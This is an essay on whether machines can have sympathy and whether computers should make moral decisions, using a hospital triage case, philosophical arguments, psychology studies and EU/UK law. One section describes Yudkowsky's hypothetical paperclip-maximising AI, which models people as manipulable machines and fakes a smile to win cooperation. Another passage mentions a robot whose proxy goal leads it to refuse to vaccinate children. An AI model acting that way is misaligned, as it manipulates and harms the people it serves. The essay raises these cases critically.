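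Suppose an infant is crying on a ward, and the infant in the next cot hears it and starts to cry too. This is emotional contagion, in which one individual catches a feeling from another, perhaps without knowing whose feeling it was or wanting to help. A nurse recognises that the cry is from hunger, which takes cognitive empathy. The infant's distress also distresses a visitor, but he only wants his own distress to end, so he goes to look for earplugs. The infant's father has sympathy, because he wants the infant fed and would want this even if he couldn't hear the crying.

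Smith used "sympathy" for fellow-feeling with any emotion and "compassion" only for fellow-feeling with sorrow. By his usage, the father's pleasure when the infant laughs is sympathy but not compassion.

Hume's four steps combine cognitive empathy with something like contagion. The nurse infers B's fear and then feels it, but the mechanism doesn't determine whether she will comfort B or leave the room.

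### Why a machine might understand people and not care

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar distinction between empathy and sympathy in *Sympathetic Minds*, an essay in his collection *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. He argues that a human brain is too complicated for anyone to understand from scratch, so people predict each other by making their own brains behave like the other person's, which he calls empathy. In sympathy, the other person's state also works as a reward or punishment for us, so we smile when they smile and hurt when they hurt.

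Yudkowsky connected both with mirror neurons, cells that are active when an animal does something and when it sees another do the same. Neuroscientists disagree about how much these cells explain. He suggested that once brains could imitate other minds to predict them, evolution needed only a small change to make others' pain unpleasant. A mother who winced whenever her child winced would help the child in many situations, and the same tendency would later have helped people keep their allies.

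An AI could predict people without sympathizing with them. Yudkowsky imagined a machine whose only goal is to produce as many paperclips as possible. It could predict people by building a separate model of them, as an engineer can predict how a bridge will behave without becoming like a bridge. Nothing in the model would make a person's pain count against an action. The machine would see people as "just machines with pressable buttons", and it might display a smile to make them cooperate.

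This is a good argument against expecting a machine to become sympathetic just by getting better at understanding people. It doesn't show that nobody could build a sympathetic machine, since the machine in Yudkowsky's example has a goal that leaves people out. Language models are a less clear case than the paperclip machine, because developers train them on human writing and then train them to be helpful. But being able to predict what a frightened person will write is still only cognitive empathy, which the torturer also has.

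### An experiment on sharing food

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) uses a simulation to test whether seeing another's need is enough to make an agent help. In homeostasis, a body keeps its internal state within the range it needs to survive. The simulated agents are small neural networks that must maintain an energy level and learn by trial and error from rewards.

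The simplest task was based on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food. The other, the Partner, has none and can't act. Each agent's energy is either High or Low. At every step, High energy has a 10% chance of dropping to Low, where it stays until the agent eats. The Possessor can EAT, which sets its own energy to High, or PASS, which sets the Partner's energy to High. If either agent's energy stays Low for ten steps, the run ends.

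The reward depends on a quantity called the drive, *D*, which measures how far an agent is from the state it should be in. Yoshida and Man set *D* = −ln 0.95 ≈ 0.05 when energy is High and *D* = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.00 when it is Low. The reward for a step is proportional to the fall in the drive:

*r*<sub>t+1</sub> = *β*(*D*<sub>t</sub> − *D*<sub>t+1</sub>)

If the constant *β* is 1, an agent gains about 2.94 when its energy rises from Low to High and loses the same amount when it falls back to Low.

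Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the Possessor. One knew only its own energy and was rewarded only for that. Another could also see the Partner's energy, which they call cognitive empathy. In a third version, which they call affective empathy, the Possessor couldn't see the Partner's energy but its drive was coupled to the Partner's:

*D* = *D*<sub>possessor</sub> + 0.5 × *D*<sub>partner</sub>

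Restoring the Partner's energy then gave the Possessor a reward of about 1.47, half the reward for restoring its own. The last version included the coupling and also let the Possessor see the Partner's energy.

The Possessor that had access only to its own state rarely passed food, and its runs stayed short. Giving it access to the Partner's energy level made little difference. With coupling, it learned to share, and both agents maintained their energy through long runs. The coupled Possessor without access to the Partner's energy level passed food very often, whether or not the Partner needed it. The one with access was more likely to pass food when the Partner's energy was Low.

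In two larger environments, agents again learned to help only when their drives were coupled. In one, the Possessor had to fetch food from one end of a row of five squares and carry it to the Partner at the other end. In the other, both agents moved around an open field, and an occasional accident left one unable to move until the other fed it.

So far the simulation had simply given the Possessor the Partner's true state. In a final experiment, the Possessor had to infer it. Each agent's energy level produced an "expression", a set of five numbers, by a fixed formula that both agents shared. The Possessor learned to work out its own energy from its own expression, and then applied what it had learned to the Partner's. This is surprisingly close to Hume's sequence. The Possessor starts from an outward sign and infers the state behind it by relying on the Partner's resemblance to itself, and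 the coupling then makes that state matter to the Possessor. On the row of five squares, the runs had these average lengths:

| Version of the Possessor | Steps after learning to read expressions | Steps without learning to read them |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the Partner's state, no coupling | 342 | 295 |
| Coupled to the inferred state, which it can't otherwise use | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Infers the state and is coupled to it | 2,812 | 1,182 |

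The averages for the coupled versions are uncertain, some by about 800 steps either way, but they differ greatly from the uncoupled version's. Yoshida and Man were surprised that coupling helped even when the Possessor had not learned to read expressions, and they don't have a firm explanation.

### How much the experiment proves

The reward rule explains why the uncoupled Possessor doesn't share. As Yoshida and Man point out, eating is always its best action, because passing food earns it nothing and leaves its own energy at risk. It doesn't even have much reason to prevent the Partner's starvation from ending the run, since the rule rewards improvement and not survival. Seeing the Partner's energy couldn't change any of this. The food-sharing task therefore illustrates, more than it establishes, that information about someone's need doesn't supply a motive to meet it. The open field is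 somewhat better evidence. Either agent there might need rescuing, so both could have benefited from a habit of mutual help, but the uncoupled agents still didn't learn one.

The experiment doesn't show that coupling is necessary for helping. A programmer could have rewarded the Possessor for obeying a rule to feed hungry partners, and it would presumably have learned to feed them without any coupling.

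It is also unclear whether the coupled Possessor resembles the father on the ward or the visitor, because feeding the Partner was the only way to lower the part of its drive that came from the Partner's hunger. An experimenter could test this by adding an action that cut the coupling but left the Partner hungry, and seeing which action the Possessor chose. The version that couldn't see its Partner is even further from sympathy, because it had learned a habit of giving food away and wasn't responding to anyone's need at the time.

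The Possessor had only one Partner and never had to decide which of two should eat, so the experiment has no bearing on how a sympathetic machine would choose between A and B. It does show that engineers can make one agent's welfare part of another's motivation, and that in a simple world this leads to helping when information alone does not.

### Functional and felt sympathy

The Possessor in the food-sharing task is a tiny network, and there is no reason to think it feels anything when its Partner goes hungry. If it has sympathy at all, it has only functional sympathy, a state that guides judgment and action as sympathy does, whether or not it involves feeling. Felt sympathy includes conscious experience. The nurse who is frightened for B has felt sympathy, and hers is also functional if it leads her to help.

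Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that no machine can be a moral agent without feeling. A zombie, in philosophy, is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a human being but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity, keep its promises and apologise for its mistakes, and would never feel pity or guilt. Véliz thinks algorithms resemble moral zombies in some of what they do, and that neither can be a moral agent. Her main argument can be set out like this:

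1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons and to answer for what it does.
2. To act for moral reasons, an agent must care about others' interests and understand what it means to harm them.
3. Only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can care about anything, or understand what it means to hurt someone.
4. Algorithms feel nothing.
5. So algorithms are not moral agents.

Véliz admits that she can't prove the fourth premise, but she says we can't prove that rocks aren't sentient either, and she puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks algorithms are. She allows that robots might one day have feelings, perhaps if they had bodies like ours.

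Most of the dispute is about the third premise. Suppose a woman asks a moral zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that it has responded to the woman's reason, since it has never felt pain and so doesn't know what she is complaining about. Véliz accepts that people can sympathise with pains they haven't had, such as the pain of childbirth, but thinks they must have some experience of pain to do so. She argues that without feeling, an agent's values are only items on a list with numbers attached, and that "entities that do not feel cannot value".

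A functionalist would reply that whether something is a moral agent depends on how its states work. If the zombie moves because the woman is in pain, would have stayed put if she weren't, and takes more care where it stands from then on, her pain has functioned fully as a reason. DeBaets (2014) takes a similar position in *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*. She argues that a moral agent needs empathy, by which she means recognising that others have needs of their own and giving those needs moral weight. But she doesn't think it needs humanlike consciousness, because an agent's decisions and actions matter at least as much as the processing behind them.

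In reply to the functionalist, Véliz doubts that engineers will ever build a machine that behaves as well as a good person, because programs pursue stand-ins for what matters morally. A robot told not to make people cry, for example, would refuse to vaccinate children. This danger is real, but her doubt is a prediction about how machines will behave, and a moral zombie by definition behaves as well as we do. The danger is also clearest for machines that follow a list of instructions. Véliz also argues that if we treat algorithms as moral agents, the people who make and use them will escape blame. That may be a good reason not to hold machines responsible, but a machine could be moved by a patient's need even if it isn't an appropriate target for blame.

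Véliz also uses the example of psychopaths, who may be highly intelligent and able to discuss morality but show no remorse or sympathy. This suggests that intelligence alone doesn't make a moral agent. However, a psychopath who isn't moved by his victim's pain lacks both functional and felt sympathy, so we can't learn from his case which of the two matters. To find out, we would need someone who was reliably moved by others' pain but felt nothing, and no such person is known.

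Stewart (2024), in *The human biological advantage over AI*, takes a stronger view than Véliz, arguing that ethical understanding depends on emotions that only a biological central nervous system can produce. He says a machine might act lovingly because it had calculated that this served its goals, but could change its mind "in a single processing cycle" if the calculation came out differently. Stewart is right to distrust kindness that depends on such a calculation. But a machine with functional sympathy would have others' good among its goals, so its kindness wouldn't depend on whether it served some other goal. A central nervous system also doesn't guarantee concern for others, since psychopaths have one.

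Véliz is probably right that a machine without experiences wouldn't know what pain is like. It is much less clear that a machine needs to know this to be guided by the fact that someone is in pain. If it doesn't need to, functional sympathy could be enough for making moral decisions, although the machine might still lack something that matters for blame, or for the comfort a patient gets from knowing that someone feels for them.

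### The case for judging without sympathy

Some philosophers think moral judgment doesn't need sympathy, whether functional or felt. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant described a man who helps others because he enjoys making them happy. Kant thought this deserved praise but had no true moral worth, since the man was only following an inclination that happened to match his duty. If the man's own troubles then take away his sympathy, and he still helps because he recognises that he ought to, his action has moral worth for the first time. Kant still saw a use for sympathy. He later wrote that people should not avoid sickrooms, because the feelings they have there can help them do what duty alone might not accomplish. But he thought a person could know what was right, and do it, without those feelings.

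Hume would have denied that reason alone could make someone act morally. As Moore and Gottlieb summarise his argument, morality moves people to act, but reason only establishes what is true or false, and that doesn't move anyone without some passion or desire. Hume claimed that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. Smith's humane European would never make that choice, but Hume and Kant would disagree about whether reason alone could stop him.

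Even if Hume was right, a machine needs only something that functions as a desire, which could be a trained disposition to follow a principle. The sense of justice that Howells-Whitaker and Lazar describe would be such a motive. So Hume's argument supports the view that a machine moral agent needs a motive, but not that the motive has to be sympathy.

The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson think machines may even be better off without emotions, because people often get carried away by theirs. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), which they wrote with Adam Poulsen, Ben Byford and others, they say that ethical machines lack the qualities that make humans morally responsible, which they think is "a good feature". They don't want a machine to be capable of acting unethically, and they want the blame for any misconduct to fall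 on its designers. Another contributor, Alejandro Rosas, argues that evolution gave humans both a bias towards themselves and a capacity for impartial morality, and that engineers should build only the impartial morality into machines.

The Andersons' own machines follow an ethical principle learned from cases on which ethicists agree. In one example, a patient asks a care robot for a fourth glass of wine. The duty to respect the patient's choice conflicts with the duty to prevent harm, and the robot uses the principle to decide which is stronger in this case. If the patient's doctor has asked to be told about heavy drinking, the robot contacts the doctor and doesn't bring the wine. The robot can do this without caring about the patient because people who did care have already worked out its duties.

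This approach is most convincing where such agreement exists. Where it doesn't, the Andersons recommend that humans stay involved, so on their view a machine should probably not choose between A and B by itself. A machine that does decide alone will meet cases its makers never considered. If it cares only about its principle, it will have no reason to hesitate over a harm the principle leaves out. A sympathetic machine would have a reason, but it might also be swayed by considerations that a good principle would exclude, as people are when they favour whoever is in front of them.

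### What counts as a sympathetic machine

From here on, a sympathetic machine is one that meets three conditions:

- It can usually work out how its actions would affect others' good, including the good of those who can't express what they need.
- The prospect of good or harm to others is a motive for it in its own right, and not merely a means to approval, reward or some other goal.
- This motive makes a difference to what it does, even when nobody is watching.

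These conditions describe functional sympathy, which a machine could have without feeling anything. This report uses the term "felt sympathy" where an argument depends on the feeling itself. The conditions also don't require the machine to be impartial or to understand people perfectly, and its other motives may sometimes outweigh its sympathy. None of this assumes that any existing system is sympathetic.

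The sympathetic hospital computer and an indifferent one might both give the bed to A. If the indifferent computer's only task was to allocate the bed, it would then be finished, but the sympathetic one would still have a reason to look for a bed for B.

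## The objection that only human beings should make moral decisions

Suppose tests showed that the hospital's computer weighs A's need against B's as well as any doctor does. Many people would still want a doctor to choose. More evidence of the computer's competence wouldn't persuade them, because they aren't objecting to its answers. They might object for several reasons, some much better than others.

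### How people react to machines that decide

*People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, a 2018 paper by the psychologists Bigman and Gray, reported nine studies of people in the United States and Canada. In most of them, each participant read about either a person or a machine making a grave decision, and rated on a five-point scale how permissible it was for that person or machine to decide.

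One of the stories resembles the hospital at night. A car has hit a child called Jason, who will probably be paralysed. Surgery could repair his spinal cord but has a 5% chance of killing him. It can't wait, and nobody can reach his parents. Either Dr. Jones or a computer called HealthComp decides to operate. The average ratings for this story and three others were:

| Decision | Human decides | Machine decides |
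|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to release prisoners on parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Operating on Jason, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Operating on Jason, who recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| A drone strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |

Participants rated the machine lower even when Jason recovered, so they weren't simply expecting it to fail. They also thought the machines had a limited ability to think and almost no ability to feel. These beliefs statistically accounted for much of the difference in permissibility, though when Jason recovered, only the beliefs about thinking did. These correlations can't show that the beliefs caused the aversion. Bigman and Gray also didn't test decisions without moral content, so people may dislike machines making important decisions of any kind.

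When another 100 participants could choose who should decide about Jason, 4 chose HealthComp, 32 chose Dr. Jones, and 64 chose Dr. Jones with advice from HealthComp. Track records made a large difference, but only when participants compared the two. When both had a success rate of 75%, 7% of participants chose HealthComp, and when HealthComp's rate was 95%, 72% did. In a separate experiment, each participant read about just one of the two and learned that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average. A success rate of 95% didn't significantly improve the rating of either one in that experiment.

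Later experiments have found the same aversion in some cases but not in others. In *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, participants again thought it less permissible for an AI than for a human driver to choose who would die in a crash. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* compared two well-known cases. In one, a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one person, and participants objected to an AI making the choice. In the other, the only way to stop the trolley is to push someone off a footbridge into its path. Participants objected to the pushing and cared much less whether a human or an AI had decided on it.

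People may also be reacting to the moral theory they think a machine would use. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, by Myers and Everett, reports four studies with 2,604 participants in all. Participants expected an artificial adviser to be more utilitarian, meaning more inclined to do whatever produces the best total result, and they distrusted advisers who reasoned that way.

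The machine's role matters too. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, asked 302 Americans about a clothing company that wanted to avoid forced labour. Participants rated whether a human or an AI would produce more ethical results in a given role, from 0 (human) to 100 (AI). The average was 47 when the role was to apply outside standards that the company had already accepted, and 34 when it was to decide what the standards should be. Participants who read about applying standards were more likely to mention that an AI has no ulterior motives (35% against 18%), while those who read about setting them were more likely to say that moral questions need a human (52% against 33%). Even for applying standards, participants didn't favour the AI, though the average was close to an even split. Still, people might accept a hospital computer that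 applies the committee's ruling and reject one that weighs need against benefit itself.

People are averse to machines making moral decisions, but that doesn't prove machines shouldn't make them. Bigman and Gray give aversion to vaccines as an example of a misplaced aversion that can affect policy. In their results, people's reaction to HealthComp depended on whether they saw its record next to the doctor's. The record is equally good either way, so that reaction is a poor guide to whether HealthComp should decide. Public feeling still matters, because patients who fear a hospital's computer may avoid the hospital, but whether their fear is justified depends on the reasons for it.

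### Being human as the qualification

The simplest argument makes being human the qualification:

1. Only human beings are entitled to make moral decisions.
2. No computer is a human being.
3. So no computer is entitled to make moral decisions.

The first premise needs a defence, because accepting it means accepting nearly all of the conclusion. A newborn baby is human, and nobody would let it choose between A and B. Visitors from another planet would not be human, but if they understood what was at stake for both patients and cared about it, it would be strange to ignore their judgment because of their biology. This suggests that what matters is something most adult humans have, rather than being human itself.

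The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza made a similar point about rights in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015). They argued that if one being deserves more moral consideration than another, there must be a relevant difference between them. They thought there could be an AI with no relevant difference from human beings, and that it would deserve similar consideration. In their view only psychological and social properties are relevant, so it doesn't matter whether a being is made of cells or silicon.

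Their argument applies only partly to decisions. Moor's distinction between the ability to decide and the power to decide explains why. A Norwegian who has never lived in Britain might weigh the evidence in a London trial as well as any juror, but she can't sit on the jury. She is excluded because she doesn't belong to the community in whose name the court acts, and nobody thinks this insults her judgment. So a social difference can be relevant even between people who judge equally well. But a community can admit new members, and biology doesn't settle whether it should admit a machine. Anyone who wants to exclude all machines has to name a relevant difference and show that every machine will have it.

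### Weizenbaum's outsiders

Joseph Weizenbaum thought the difference was that computers are outsiders to human life. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, and it disturbed him how readily people confided in it. In a passage that Moor quotes, Weizenbaum wrote that a computer's intelligence must always be "absolutely alien to any and all authentic human concerns". Even to ask what a judge or psychiatrist knows that people couldn't tell a computer was, he thought, "a monstrous obscenity". His argument has roughly this form:

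1. A decision about someone's life should rest on grounds that suit the human situation it concerns.
2. Outsiders to human life decide on grounds that don't suit it.
3. Computers will always be outsiders to human life.
4. So people shouldn't let computers make such decisions, even if some of the decisions turn out to be correct.

Moor used the example of a visiting doctor, who needs only information to be competent, against the second premise. He added that a computer never has bacterial infections but may be very good at making decisions about them. He also thought Weizenbaum was unclear about what he meant by the "bases" of a decision. If Weizenbaum meant the computer's internal workings, it isn't obvious why they have to resemble ours. If he meant the reasons the computer could give, he had not shown that they must always be unacceptable. But Moor allowed that there may be good reasons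 not to give outsiders power, however competent they are.

This answers Weizenbaum if outsiders lack only information. But he may have meant that some of what a judge knows can't be passed on as information. A judge who sentences a young man to ten years knows what it is like to be young and to lose time. *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, an essay from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, defends this kind of view. It allows that a computer might one day know moral facts, but argues that it couldn't fully understand how much they matter. We know that torture is wrong partly because we have felt pain and know how unbearable it can be. Véliz's argument about moral zombies relies on a similar idea.

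Experience clearly helps people see what is at stake, but they may not need it to give a consideration its proper weight. Judges treat murder as worse than theft, though none of them has experienced death. A surgeon who has never been paralysed may understand very well why Jason should take a 5% risk of death to avoid paralysis. A computer that consistently treated paralysis as a grave loss, and accepted small risks but not large ones to prevent it, would be giving paralysis weight even if it had never experienced it. Being an outsider can also be useful. Smith's impartial spectator is valuable because he has no stake in the quarrel, and a town divided by a feud may do well to bring in a judge from elsewhere.

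However, neither Weizenbaum's conclusion nor the Oxford essay's depends on computers making bad decisions. The essay argues that a computer's decisions differ in kind from a person's because someone harmed by a moral agent can say that the agent wronged her. If a computer harms her, she may have nobody to say this to.

### Who would answer for B's death

In 1979, the year of Moor's article, an IBM presentation contained a slide stating that "a computer can never be held accountable" and that a computer must therefore never make a management decision. The slide reappears in the Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), which notes that computers now make high-stakes decisions in a growing range of fields. The reasoning on the slide is incomplete, because a computer's lack of accountability is a problem only if nobody else can answer for what it does. A fuller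 version would be:

1. If a decision wrongs someone, somebody should be responsible for it.
2. A computer can't be responsible for its decisions.
3. The people who built and installed the computer can't fairly take the blame for a decision that they neither made nor could have foreseen.
4. So if a computer decides alone, it may wrong someone without anybody being responsible.
5. People shouldn't create arrangements in which this can happen.

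The fourth step describes what philosophers call a responsibility gap, a harm for which it would be unfair to hold either the machine or any person responsible.

Formosa and Ryan think that people can close such gaps by regulation or convention. A dog's owner, for example, doesn't fully control the dog but may still be held responsible for what it does. They also describe a proposal by Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin for self-driving cars, under which every user would pay a compulsory tax or insurance premium to cover the harm the cars do. Some gaps would remain, because people often want to see a particular person punished, and an insurance fund can't satisfy that wish. John Danaher calls this a "retribution gap".

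The size of the gap at the hospital would depend on what went wrong. Suppose the computer gives the bed to A, and B dies. If a nurse had typed in the wrong blood pressure, or the hospital had never checked whether the computer favours whoever is first on the list, people are responsible in the ordinary way. If the computer made a reasonable choice between two strong claims, B's death may be nobody's fault. But the same would be true if a doctor had made that choice, so the computer didn't create this gap.

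The hard case is one where the computer passed over B for a bad reason that the hospital's thorough tests had not revealed, such as B's accent in a recorded interview. A doctor who did this would be guilty of an injustice. When the computer does it, B suffers the same injustice, but perhaps nobody is guilty of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes looking back to establish who was at fault from looking ahead to establish who has which duties. The law can make the hospital pay B's family, investigate, and repair the computer or switch it off. Someone can accept these duties in advance, but the law cannot make an innocent person guilty afterwards.

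In *Why machines cannot be moral*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow takes a stricter view of responsibility. He holds that if a machine's use raises ethical questions its designers and users couldn't anticipate, one or both of them become responsible for whatever it does. He thinks they should consider this before they use the machine, and that it may be a strong reason not to if the stakes are high enough. This seems the right attitude for a hospital to take. But a hospital could knowingly accept the risk, so the argument doesn't show that only humans should make moral decisions. It does suggest that giving a computer the power to make such decisions would be wrong if nobody was willing to take responsibility for the result.

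People may also use a computer to avoid blame for their own decisions. In Moor's example, a company's spokesman announces that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff, but the computer only worked out which fifth of the staff had been there the shortest time. The managers decided how many people to dismiss and by what rule. This could happen even if no computer ever made a moral decision, and it may be more common than a true gap in responsibility. It is also easier if people are ready to blame the machine. Bigman, Waytz and colleagues, in *Holding Robots Responsible*, expect people to see robots as more responsible for wrongdoing as robots become more autonomous, especially if the robots seem to have intentions and free will or look human.

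### Standing behind a decision

Sparrow's main argument draws on the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita, who thinks that ethics is personal in a way that science isn't. In Sparrow's example, Adam's father, Zack, is in a coma after a car crash. If Adam asks the doctors to do no more, Zack will most likely die, and his organs could save three people. If they keep treating him, Zack will probably live for another ten years, with a reduced quality of life. Adam can't decide, so he installs an app that very accurately predicts what a panel of ethics experts would advise. He does what it suggests and sleeps well.

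Sparrow expects most readers to find Adam's behaviour a caricature of moral thinking. But it isn't shallow for Brian to use an app to work out the interest on a mortgage, or for Charles to let a good mechanic decide what is wrong with his car. It doesn't matter who does Brian's calculation, but nobody else can make Adam's decision for him. If Adam later thinks his decision was wrong, he will feel remorse for what he did, and having followed good advice won't console him.

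From this Sparrow reaches two conclusions about machines:

1. A moral decision belongs to a particular person, who has to live with it and may come to feel remorse for it.
2. A computer has no life that guilt could ruin or forgiveness could change, so it can't feel remorse.
3. So a computer's decisions are not moral decisions of its own.
4. Moral advice carries weight only if the adviser can stand behind it, and this requires a life, a face and a voice that reveal how seriously the adviser means it.
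5. A computer has none of these.
6. So a computer's moral advice has no authority.

Sparrow illustrates the fourth premise by observing that a sentence that is profound when an admirable person says it may be banal when printed on a tea towel. A computer has no life or face to lend weight to its words, so he concludes, "Wise machines cannot distinguish themselves from foolish machines."

Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, changed the story. In her version, an AI called Hal has spent so long with Adam that it can predict most of his choices. Adam is too distressed to decide, and time is running out. He considers tossing a coin, but that seems flippant. Because he knew his father best and Hal knows him best, he asks Hal. Gogoshin doesn't think this Adam deserves criticism, and he remains responsible for what he does. She also answers the tea towel example by saying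 that she might read a moral message on one, know nothing about who put it there, and conclude after some thought that she should take it seriously.

Gogoshin's story is good evidence that it can be reasonable to consult a machine, but Hal only predicts what Adam would decide if he could think clearly. If Adam had bad values, Hal would predict a bad decision. So we can't learn from the story whether a machine could be trusted to make a decision of its own, and Gogoshin accepts that being a good adviser isn't the same as being ethical.

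Her doubts about remorse weaken Sparrow's argument more. People use remorse to correct themselves, and we tend to trust people more if we know they can feel it. But this is how human morality works, and a machine might be able to notice what matters morally, and be moved by it, without feeling remorse. She also thinks that most human wrongdoing comes from selfishness, impulsiveness or inattention rather than from not knowing what is right. A machine that always acted on its own advice would avoid many of these failings.

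The requirement of an expressive face is hard to defend. A person who can move only one eyelid can still give serious moral advice by blinking out letters. We would trust the advice because of what we knew about that person's life, so Sparrow's point about life histories is better than his point about faces. But we can also tell wise advisers from foolish ones by asking for their reasons and checking whether their judgment holds when irrelevant details change.

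Sparrow's argument is also much more convincing in Adam's case than in the hospital's. Adam is deciding about his father, and it matters that the decision comes from a son. The doctor who chooses between A and B is a stranger to both, and we hope that any other good doctor would choose the same way. If her decision reflected her own life history, B's family could reasonably complain. They might still want the choice to weigh on whoever made it, but a person can take a decision seriously on behalf of an institution without owning it as Adam owns his.

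### Losing moral skill

Another ground for the objection concerns what would happen to people. The philosopher Shannon Vallor has warned that we could lose moral skills if machines exercised them for us, much as weavers lost their skills to machinery. Her worry can support an argument against letting machines decide:

1. People develop and keep moral skill by making moral decisions.
2. The more of these decisions machines make, the fewer people make.
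3. So if machines make many of them, people will lose moral skill.
4. People need this skill, if only to judge whether the machines are deciding well.
5. So people shouldn't let machines make many moral decisions.

Formosa and Ryan accept that this worry is important, but point out that it depends on how widely people use the machines. A single machine moral agent in a laboratory won't make anybody worse at ethics. They would be more cautious about robots that care for vulnerable people, since care work exercises important moral skills. They also think it would be perverse to refuse to build better decision makers just so that we can keep making worse decisions ourselves. People could still practise their moral skills in their relationships and their own lives, and through novels, video games and virtual environments.

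This is a good reply if moral skill is general, so that someone who reads widely and treats her friends well is prepared to choose between two patients, but it is weaker if moral skill is like a surgeon's and needs practice on real cases. If the computer allocated every bed for ten years, many of the doctors supervising it would never have made the decision themselves. They would have the authority to override it but little idea when to. A hospital could limit the damage by leaving some allocations to doctors, or by having doctors write down their own answer before they see the computer's.

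Ethical Systems' *The Case Against A.I. Controlling Our Moral Compass* suggests that the public's aversion to machines may be a good thing, because ethics requires uncomfortable thinking that we might be tempted to leave to machines. The temptation is real, but people already avoid such thinking by deferring to superiors and custom. Whether a machine makes this worse depends partly on whether it gives people reasons to consider or just answers to accept.

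### Self-government

A society could keep all its moral skill and still lose control of its moral choices. This worry leads to a separate argument:

1. The members of a society are entitled to settle for themselves how their values apply to disputed cases.
2. A computer that decides enough of these cases settles it for them.
3. So a society that lets computers do this gives up part of its self-government.

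Societies already hand over many disputed cases to judges, medical committees and central banks, and we don't usually say they have stopped governing themselves. They choose who gets this power, and can limit it or take it back. A society could treat a computer the same way. Formosa and Ryan suggest using machines as advisers when there is no hurry, and they don't think people will want to leave some choices, such as how to vote, to a machine. The objection is strongest when a society can't easily change its mind, either because nobody is left who can do the job or because nobody has noticed the combined effect of the computer's decisions.

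Moor looked for a rule that would mark the limit. He considered three maxims, thought each of them plausible, and rejected all three.

| Maxim | Why it is plausible | Moor's counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Computers should never make decisions that humans want to make. | People value the freedom to choose. A computer that decided which shoe you put on first would make your life worse. | A computer makes medical decisions so well that it saves many lives and prevents much suffering. |
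| Computers should never make decisions that humans can make more competently. | Nobody wants the less competent judge in a matter of life and death. | Some factory work and long space flights are so dull or dangerous that sparing people is worth some loss of competence. |
| Computers should never make decisions that humans cannot override. | In many stories, computers take control and enslave people. | Computers drive cars safely, and the accident rate soars when people take over. |

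In each counterexample, the results are better if people break the maxim. This fits Moor's general view that we should treat computer decisions as instruments for achieving our goals. The argument won't persuade someone who thinks that people have a right to make certain decisions even if they make them badly. Moor's medical example also proves less than he wanted. The computer diagnoses illnesses and suggests treatments, and a patient could welcome its help and still refuse the treatment. The car example works because everyone agrees that fewer crashes are better. The choice between A and B has no comparable measure, so a hospital couldn't show from its records that doctors who overrode the computer had made things worse.

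Moor's only remaining prohibition was that computers should not decide our basic goals and values, or the priorities among them. It would rule out, for example, a computer that treated inconsistency as a mark of good reasoning.

The computer ethicist Deborah G. Johnson doubts that anyone can enforce such a ban. In *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'* (2025), she argues that values are so intertwined with computer decision making that it isn't possible to keep computers from choosing them. In the case of the last bed, for example, even choosing a unit for measuring benefit is a moral decision, which the computer has to make if nobody else has.

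If Johnson is right, Moor's ban is either too broad or too narrow. A strict reading would cover almost every moral decision, including most of those he wanted to leave open. A loose reading would forbid only dramatic changes, such as a computer deciding that human life doesn't matter, and would allow many small changes that could add up to something similar. It may be better to ban computers only from making the final decision about values. A computer could then rank need above benefit tonight, provided that people find out how it ranks them and can change the ranking tomorrow. That change would come too late to help B, who needs the bed tonight, but this rule would protect self-government better than a ban on all decisions about values, which no useful computer could obey.

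### The law and the Pope

European law already limits decisions that no human takes part in. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human intervene, and can contest the decision. The rules are tighter for health data. A hospital that wanted its computer to choose between A and B without a human would need either their explicit consent, which A couldn't give if unconscious, or a law that allowed it for reasons of substantial public interest.

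Having a person sign off on a decision isn't always enough to avoid the rule. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. Similarly, if a doctor approved whatever the hospital's computer recommended, the decision might still count as automated. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also requires that people be able to oversee and override high-risk systems, including those for the emergency triage of patients.

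The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed Britain's version of the privacy rule. Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically, as long as they inform the people affected and let them obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, including health data.

None of these laws treats a machine's decision as wrong in itself, since they all let people consent to one. They mainly protect people's ability to appeal to a human. An appeal can help someone who is refused a loan, because the bank can still grant it a week late, but it helps B much less, because B may die before anyone reads it.

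Pope Leo XIV takes a firmer position. In October 2026 he said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight, and he warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. If the hospital's computer were a legal person, for example, the hospital could try to shift the blame for B's death onto it. But oversight is a weaker requirement than human choice. A doctor who watched the computer's decisions and could stop any of them would be overseeing it, even if she never chose a patient herself.

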